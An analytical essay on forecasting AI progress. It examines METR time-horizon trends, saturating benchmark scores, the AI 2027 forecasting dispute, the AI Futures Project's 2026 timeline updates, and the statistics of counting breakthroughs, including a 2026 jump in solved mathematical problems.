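An infinite horizon can be interpreted as an AI matching people on tasks of any length. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI that matched them on short tasks could match them on longer ones too if its success fell no faster with length than theirs. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses a trend in this direction in METR's β coefficients, but says that the trend is noisy and that extrapolating the horizon itself probably makes more sense. The figure in the title, about 840,000 years,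 shows how unstable a horizon becomes when success hardly depends on task length.

For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Doubling times have since shortened, which makes faster-than-exponential growth more plausible, but a single switch to a steeper exponential around 2023 or 2024 would explain them equally well.

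Recent forecasts have erred mostly by being too slow. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The November reports put it at about 40 hours. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a larger miss, in a forecast of how long a task AI can do without writing out its reasoning. That forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes within months.

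### Scores that stop at 100%

A benchmark can level off even if the capability behind it keeps growing. METR's own formula shows how. Rearranged, it gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t).

If the time horizon h grows exponentially, ln h rises linearly over time, and so do the log-odds of success on tasks of a fixed length t. The score on those tasks therefore follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, while h grows without limit. With a slope β of 0.8 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the score goes from 10% to 90% in about 2.4 years. A forecaster who looked only at the score would see an inflection point at 50%, even though the time horizon was still growing at the same exponential rate.

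Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions across many disciplines, are now on the flatter part of their curve. Phan and colleagues, who introduced the test in January 2025, reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools. The score's log-odds rose from −2.44 to 1.06 in 22 months, or about 1.9 a year. If they keep rising at that pace, the score will be about 95% in November 2027 and 99% a year later. The score rose by an average of 36 percentage points a year until November 2026, but would rise by 21 in the next year and 4 in the year after.

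That slowdown would come entirely from the percentage scale. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because access to tools accounts for some of the increase. Errors in the answer key can also keep the highest possible score below 100%. A two-year plateau at 75% on questions known to be sound would be more informative, because scores would still have plenty of room to rise.

METR's measure has no maximum score, but it can run out of hard tasks. When a model solves nearly every task, the data no longer determine the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The confidence interval then widens, so saturation shows up as noisier estimates instead of a plateau. This happened in early 2026, and METR responded by adding longer tasks.

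Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. To say that progress is exponential or slowing, a forecaster needs a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI provides one. The objection holds for the shape of the curve, since the same progress is exponential in hours, linear in log hours and S-shaped in percentages. It matters less for predicting when AI will reach a threshold, because changing the scale does not change that date. But the forecaster still needs a scale on which past progress was regular enough to extrapolate.

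### Work that is harder to check

Nearly all these measurements use tasks that a computer can score. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so AI might be improving quickly at them and slowly at everything else. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools, but there was only a year of earlier data, which was too little for a strong test.

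METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

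*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates that the leading models of September 2026 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on the METR scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When the same models are compared, the gap is still 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict.

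Some of this gap comes from using 80% success as the standard. Some real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing information. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible for such reasons. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With a β of 0.8, the 80% horizon is 32 times shorter than the 50% horizon on possible tasks, compared with about 6 times if every task is possible. Naam discusses impossible tasks as an objection to his argument.

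The OpenAI data also do not show a plateau. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. If β is again 0.8, this rise is equivalent to the horizon doubling every 3.7 months. But that value of β comes from METR's tidier tasks, and OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Naam provides strong evidence that AI's practical ability is far lower than the benchmarks suggest, but weaker evidence on whether growth has slowed, because he compares only a few months.

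If practical horizons are 33 times shorter but double at the same speed, they are five doublings behind, which delays a forecast by about 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If they grow more slowly, the delay gets longer every year.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superhuman during 2027. They later stressed that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median dates were later. A supplement used two methods to forecast when AI would match the best human programmers. The first extrapolated METR's time horizon. The second fitted a logistic curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that each take an expert about eight hours, and then estimated how long AI would take to close the remaining gaps between the benchmark and real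 work.

RE-Bench has no natural maximum, because a better solution can always score higher. Forecasters therefore have to choose the ceiling of the logistic curve, and their choice affects the forecast. Suppose, hypothetically, that the best score is 1.0 and rising by 0.5 a year, and the target is 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.6, AI reaches the target after 1.65 years. With a ceiling of 2 it takes 1.1 years, and with a ceiling of 3 it takes about 0.9.

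In June 2025 the blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He argued that the models' curves had little support in theory or data, and that the simulations left out the uncertainty in important parameters. He mainly criticised the faster-than-exponential version of the time-horizon method, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

The objection is easy to check by assuming the first doubling takes four months. The table shows how long a given number of doublings takes if each is shorter than the last by a fixed percentage.

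| Doublings needed | No shortening | 5% shorter each time | 10% shorter | 15% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 months | 32 months | 26 months | 21 months |
| 20 | 80 months | 51 months | 35 months | 26 months |
| 30 | 120 months | 63 months | 38 months | 26 months |

Moving the target from 10 doublings away to 30 makes it a million times further away but adds only a year in the 10% column. The forecast depends mostly on the 10% figure and hardly at all on the starting horizon or the target. A simulation that varies the other inputs but keeps this figure fixed will produce far too narrow a range of dates.

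The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and revised their model. They still defended faster-than-exponential growth as a judgment about the future. In their view, an AI that can manage a month-long project needs few new skills to manage a year-long one. This argument is reasonable, but it means the forecast rested more on an opinion about skills than on the fitted curve.

Early results favoured the critics. A commenter in tdo's discussion noted that the faster-than-exponential line put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes in August. Another pointed out that leading models scored about 75% on a programming benchmark where the scenario had predicted 85%. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, an estimate they later raised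 to 75%. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put the pace at 70% to 90%. The scenario overestimated the pace of progress, but its error was much smaller than that of a forecast of an imminent plateau.

### Curves inside the newer models

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced these methods with a simulation of AI research. Its median date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the earlier model's, mainly because of better modelling rather than disappointing new data. The modelling changes included a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding.

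The model still relied on a curve, the trend in METR's horizon, to estimate how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would require. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project lists two large weaknesses of this approach. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and forecasters disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend upwards.

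The project therefore added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. With these inputs, uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the method forecasts an Automated Coder in May 2028.

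The estimate of present uplift is a weak point in the forecast. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in a survey, while METR found 1.04 to 1.2 in a study and warned that its figures were probably too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the forecast date to about May 2029. A doubling time of 3.5 months instead of five brings it forward to November 2027. Assuming exponential growth makes the forecast less sensitive to both numbers than assuming linear growth would, but whether uplift grows exponentially is as uncertain as whether horizons do.

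Thomas Kwa's simpler model of 2026 uses a logistic curve in a different place. The share f of AI research that AI can automate is logistic in the logarithm of effective compute C:

f = 1 / (1 + (C₅₀/C)^v),

where C₅₀ is the compute at which AI automates half of the work and v sets the steepness. A ceiling is appropriate here, as it is for market shares. If v is 1, going from 10% to 90% automation takes 81 times as much compute, and going from 90% to 99% takes another 11 times.

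A levelling share does not mean that research levels off. If human researchers do only the work that AI cannot, each of them can support 1/(1 − f) times as much research as before. Substituting the formula for f gives

1/(1 − f) = 1 + (C/C₅₀)^v,

which has no ceiling. Going from 90% to 99% looks like the flat end of an S-curve, but it multiplies the research each person can support by ten. Other limits, such as the computing power available for experiments, could still slow progress. They have to enter the model separately, because the logistic curve for automation does not include them.

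### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier during 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, while his co-authors' medians were January 2029 and January 2030. Eli Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so the model allowed for a long delay.

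The largest change came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

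Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The speedup also came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. On this measure, they had made their forecast worse when they revised it to predict dates years later.

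All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such an AI would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI and keep a team of the world's best. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is close to AGI as defined here.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
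|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Trend in how much research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Trend in speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

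These methods agree partly because they share evidence, including METR's estimate and Anthropic's reports about its own work. The last method also keeps only runs that were very unlikely under the model, so it depends heavily on the value of 1.7. Converting METR's full range in the same way gives values from 1.2 to 2.4. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model gave later dates because the acceleration built up more gradually in the remaining runs.

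Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the published graph and found that it also fits a one-time jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. METR had argued against a jump with no acceleration. A jump with a smaller acceleration would still mean faster growth, but extrapolating the average of the two would make the forecast dates too early.

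Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees strong evidence for an earlier date of full research automation, but only moderate evidence for an explosive acceleration afterwards. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the most severe bottlenecks, but milder ones could still appear later. If they do, AI progress could follow an S-curve whose inflection point comes after AI has automated its own research, and forecasters could not locate that point from earlier data.

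## What counts as a breakthrough, and whether the rate is stable

Lists of breakthroughs go back centuries, much further than measurements of AI capability. A forecaster can rely on this record only if its breakthroughs are comparable and the process that produced them is still at work. Economists have argued about the first condition since the 1970s. The second condition failed in mathematics in 2026, when AI systems began to solve famous problems many times faster than people ever had.

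### How lists go wrong

As Silverberg points out, there is no obvious objective way to identify radical innovations, so most people who compile lists of them have relied on expert opinion. The dates are often controversial too.

Mensch took the data for his theory about depressions from a 1958 study by Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman. Silverberg reports that Clark, Freeman and Soete criticised him in 1981 for relying on this source and for using it somewhat arbitrarily. Jewkes and his co-authors had not meant their sample to be representative, and they had looked at inventions more than innovations. An invention is the first working version of something, and an innovation is its first commercial use. Mensch's theory depends on this difference because it is about when firms put existing inventions to use. For example, Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, before the Great Depression,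 but companies did not mass-produce it until the 1940s, after the Depression.

Such errors matter less for a long-term trend than for a theory about clusters, because they hardly change the average date. If each of the roughly 230 dates in de Groot and Franses's series were wrong by ten years in a random direction, the average would typically move by about eight months. The estimated growth rate of 1.05% a year would change by about 0.02 percentage points.

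Errors that all point in the same direction are more serious. Suppose a field has ten breakthroughs every year, and people compiling a list take five years on average to recognise each one. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, a list made today would show about 5.9, 5.0, 3.9, 2.6 and 1.0 breakthroughs for the last five years, from oldest to most recent, so the field would seem to be collapsing even though its rate was constant.

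The number of problems listed as solved can also rise when people discover old solutions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), 111 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from open to solved between 2024 and August 2025, but some of the solutions were years old. A forecaster who used the date of each change would count some old solutions as new mathematics.

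Kleinknecht combined several lists of innovations and counted each innovation once for every list that included it, which Silverberg calls an implicit but rather arbitrary way of weighting them. Silverberg also reports that the sizes of innovations are highly skewed. If they followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2, for instance, the largest 1% of innovations would account for almost half of the total value, but a count would mostly measure the small ones.

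Choosing the list of problems in advance can avoid hindsight. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of open mathematical problems sorted into several tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to compare problems in pairs and a statistical model to turn the comparisons into a ranking. ProofAtlas warns that the order of closely ranked problems can be uncertain, and only 148 of the 500 entries have separately dated notes on whether the problem is still open.

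Publishing a list of open problems can change the rate it is supposed to measure. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, calls such a list "a bullseye painted on your field", because anyone can now paste a problem into a language model and ask for a solution. Listed problems may therefore be solved sooner than equally hard problems that nobody has written down.

### Huebner's declining innovation

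The same history can seem to show acceleration or decline. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and extended his law of acceleration to human thought. In 1909, he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Almost a century later, the physicist Jonathan Huebner predicted that in 2024 innovation per person would fall below its highest level in the Dark Ages.

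Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, used 7,198 events from a history of science and technology by Bunch and Hellemans. He divided the number of events in each year by the world's population and fitted a modified bell curve,

r = k₁P^k₂ × exp(−k₃[P^k₂ × (t − μ)]²).

Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is the population in billions, t is the year, and k₁, k₂, k₃ and μ are constants. The fitted rate peaks in 1873. Huebner treated the area under the curve of P × r as the limit of technology and calculated that humanity had reached 85% of it by 2004. He forecast 90% for 2018 and 95% for 2038.

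He was bound to find a limit because the area under a curve of the shape he chose is finite, whatever data it is fitted to. A falling rate per person does not require a limit. If the rate per person halved each time the population doubled, the world would keep producing the same number of innovations every year.

Huebner divides by population, but the total number of breakthroughs matters more to a forecaster than the number per person, because AGI has to be invented only once. He acknowledges that there were more innovations in the 20th century than in the 19th. Multiplying his fitted rate by the population gives about 21 events in 1873 and about 41 in 1980, falling to about 34 by 2004. On his curve, the annual total kept rising for about a century after the per-person rate peaked in 1873.

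Huebner accepts that the choice of events is subjective, but argues that a list is still useful if its compilers apply the same criteria throughout. Bunch and Hellemans were not entirely consistent, since they listed 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, most of which Huebner suggests were marginal improvements. He concludes that the true decline is steeper than his curve shows, but the effect is small because those 37 events are about 4% of the total that the curve gives for the period.

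As a check, Huebner counted patents granted to Americans per head of the US population. This measure peaked in 1916. Reason's *Creative Accounting* reports that it had fallen by half by 1985 but was back at 75% of its peak by 1999, a recovery that a bell curve fitted in 1985 would have missed.

The futurist John Smart replied to Huebner in a review. The forum post *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005) quotes his suggestion that human innovation may naturally saturate as technology meets more of people's needs and they turn to personal growth. Smart also thought innovations had become harder to notice. If he was right, a list of innovations would show a decline even if the actual rate had not fallen.

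Modis also rejected endless exponential growth. *A dark age of Innovation?* (2005) reports that he expected a long, slow decline mirroring technology's climb, rather than a plunge. In *Discussion of Huebner Article* (2005), Modis considers the argument that a shrinking share of people produces innovations.

These replies explain similar counts differently, and more counting would not settle which explanation is right. Huebner also offered a second explanation, that people were reaching the limits of the human brain. He named artificial intelligence among the inventions that could raise the rate again.

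### More discoveries, less progress

Even an accurate count of discoveries can mislead if each discovery is worth less than the one before. Suppose a field's first discovery comes after one year, the second comes half a year later, the third comes a third of a year after that, and so on. The first adds one unit of knowledge, and each later discovery adds half as much as the one before.

| Discoveries so far | Years since the start | Total knowledge, in units |
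|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 1.998 |
| 100 | 5.19 | just under 2 |

The nth discovery comes after 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n years, which is roughly ln n + 0.58. The number of discoveries by year t therefore grows exponentially, as about exp(t − 0.58). Total knowledge after n discoveries is 2 − 1/2^(n−1), which never reaches 2.

Suppose AGI requires 3 units. After five discoveries, a forecaster who weights them equally would calculate an average of 0.39 units each and conclude that eight would be enough. The eighth discovery arrives at 2.7 years, matching a good extrapolation of the count, but the total is then only 1.99 units, and no later discovery will bring it to 3.

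A forecaster can't see this from the dates alone. If the discoveries came at the same times but added 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 units and so on, total knowledge would equal the number of years since the start. It would grow steadily and pass 3 units with the eleventh discovery, shortly after year three.

Setting a minimum size for breakthroughs does not solve the problem. If the compiler of the first list accepts only discoveries worth at least 1/16 of a unit, five qualify, at ever shorter intervals. The list then suddenly stops, unless the compiler lowers the minimum to 1/32. A gradual loss of value would be even harder to notice. If each discovery were worth 99% as much as the one before, the first twenty would add 18.2 units instead of 20, but the total could never exceed 100.

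This objection applies to the Median Group's list of insights, which also counts every insight above a minimum size equally. A forecaster can respond by measuring capability directly, which would show the gains shrinking while the count accelerates.

### The jump in solved problems

Forecasts based on past counts can also be far too low. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

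If every year had matched the old record, two resolved problems would be the expected number for six months. The Poisson chance of 32 or more is then

exp(−2) × (2³²/32! + 2³³/33! + …) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁷.

The record rate is higher than the old process's average, which was about 0.9 problems a year (at most 31 problems in 34 years). The table shows whether the old process is plausible under other assumptions.

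| Assumption | Chance of a total this high |
|---|---|
| Average rate of 0.9 a year, Poisson | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Record rate of 4 a year, Poisson | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Record rate, negative binomial with α = 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Record rate, Poisson, and only 16 of the 32 really count | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Allowing for overdispersion makes the jump far more likely under the old process, but still too unlikely for that process to explain it. The jump also doesn't seem to come from an unusually easy type of result. A counterexample can sometimes be easier to find than a general proof, but djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

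The rate had changed because human mathematicians were no longer the only ones solving the problems. The earlier finding that a conjecture has a 1% chance of being proved each year applied to proofs by human mathematicians. At that rate, we would expect about 0.5 solutions among 100 problems in six months.

The count had shown no sign of this beforehand, although other evidence had. As djbinder recalls, people were mocking AI models a few years earlier for failing to multiply numbers consistently, and by mid-2025 models were winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A list of famous open problems includes only hard problems, so an AI can improve for years without solving any of them. Once it is good enough to solve one, it may be good enough to solve many. The number of breakthroughs can therefore jump suddenly even if capability grows smoothly.

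### What a break does to a fitted trend

Statisticians call such a change in the underlying process a structural break. Parameter estimates from before the break no longer apply after it, however precise they were.

Fitting one trend across a sudden jump can produce a poor forecast. Suppose mathematicians solve one problem a year for 34 years, and then 32 in year 35. A Poisson regression with a single growth trend fits the jump as part of steady growth, with the rate rising by 9.5% a year. Its fitted values are 5.4 solutions for year 34, when there was one, and 6.0 for year 35, when there were 32. It predicts about 100 solutions over the next ten years. The expected total is about 10 if the jump was a one-off, and 320 if the new rate lasts.

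The data are about 10²⁰ times as likely under a model with one rate before the break and another after it as under the smooth trend, so the break is easy to detect. Forecasting from the new rate is much harder, because a single period after the break can't show whether that rate is rising or falling. In the real data, 32 solutions in six months is a rate of 64 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44 to 90 even if nothing else is uncertain.

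The list will also run out. If AI systems keep solving 32% of the remaining problems every six months, they will solve 22 in the next six months, then 15, then 10. These numbers fall only because fewer problems remain, but a forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to the total could conclude that AI was getting worse at mathematics. To keep the count meaningful, mathematicians would have to add new problems of similar difficulty.

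Forecasters could try to allow in advance for breaks in the rate. Suppose the rate is one breakthrough a year, with a 2% chance each year of a permanent jump to 32 a year. The expected number of breakthroughs over ten years is about 42 instead of 10, although there is an 82% chance that the decade passes without a jump. The forecast depends mainly on the 2%, which forecasters can't estimate from a record without breaks.

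### When breakthroughs depend on one another

The Poisson model assumes that breakthroughs occur independently of each other. Silverberg and Verspagen tested this assumption on basic innovations and found that it held fairly well, but it can fail in AI research.

Breakthroughs can arrive together because they share a cause. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from an internal model. OpenAI said that a single AI agent with a single prompt had generated almost every result, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and used about three hours of ordinary computing time per result. No human community would have produced hundreds of results on one day. These appeared together because one model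 had become able to find them.

The number of breakthroughs is also unclear. The table shows what each figure given by Leech and colleagues would mean if every breakthrough had a 1% chance of being decisive.

| What counts as one breakthrough | Number released that day | Chance that at least one is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| A paper | 722 | 99.9% |
| A problem with a full or partial result | 372 | 98% |
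| A problem fully solved | about 234 | 90% |
| A solved problem from the ProofAtlas top 500 | 90 | 59% |
| A result worthy of a Fields Medal, the top prize for young mathematicians | at least 3 | at least 3% |
| A new model | 1 | 1% |

The chance per breakthrough therefore has no meaning without a definition of a breakthrough, and a forecaster who changes the definition has to change the chance too.

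Even with a fixed definition and the same expected number of results, dependence between results changes the chance of a decisive one. Suppose a forecaster expects 400 results next year, each with a 0.5% chance of being decisive. If they arrive independently, the chance of at least one decisive result is 86%. If they arrive in batches of 400, with one batch expected per year, it falls to 58%, because there is a 37% chance of no batch. If the results within a batch also succeed or fail together, because they share one model's strengths and weaknesses, the chance is only 0.5%.

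One breakthrough can also lead to another. One of OpenAI's papers proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Another paper shows that the Riemann zeta function, which is connected to the spacing of prime numbers, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had not been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues found four other papers in the release that cite it. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which implies the October result. Someone compiling a list of breakthroughs could count these two theorems separately or treat the first as a step towards the second.

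The mathematics of such chains is simple. If each breakthrough directly leads to n others on average, and each of those leads to n more, one initial breakthrough produces

1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n)

breakthroughs in total, as long as n is less than 1. The total is 2 when n is 0.5, 5 when n is 0.8 and 10 when n is 0.9. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until something outside the formula stops it. A small rise in n can therefore double the rate of breakthroughs, which would look like a structural break in the record.

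The jump in mathematics is better evidence for a common cause than for such a chain reaction. A new theorem rarely makes an AI model better at proving theorems, but a new training method can, so the feedback should be stronger in AI research itself. The models of automated AI research are attempts to estimate this feedback, and a forecaster who uses a Poisson process in effect assumes it is zero.

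### When counting works

The best argument for counting is that other people can check it. Huebner published his constants, so any reader can multiply his rate by the world's population and see that the total rate kept rising long after 1873. Clark, Freeman and Soete could dispute Mensch's conclusions by examining where his data came from. Critics have much less to check when an expert says only that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2035.

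Counting events also requires little judgement about what causes them. The 1% yearly chance of a proof came from waiting times alone, and it was a reasonable guide while people wrote the proofs. The method works best when compilers apply one rule throughout, the events are similar in value, the same kind of researchers will produce the next ones with similar tools, and the forecast covers a much shorter period than the record. Basic innovations meet these conditions moderately well over a decade or two, but AI breakthroughs meet them badly because AI systems are taking over part of the research.

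Counts can still show a break in the rate soon after it happens. At 0.9 solutions a year, the chance of four or more in any given six months is about 1 in 800, so four within six months would have been a good reason to abandon the old rate. At the new rate of 64 a year, four solutions take about three weeks. A forecaster of mathematical progress could therefore have corrected the forecast before most of the 32 problems were solved. A forecaster of AGI may not be able to do this, because the first decisive breakthrough after a break could be AGI itself.
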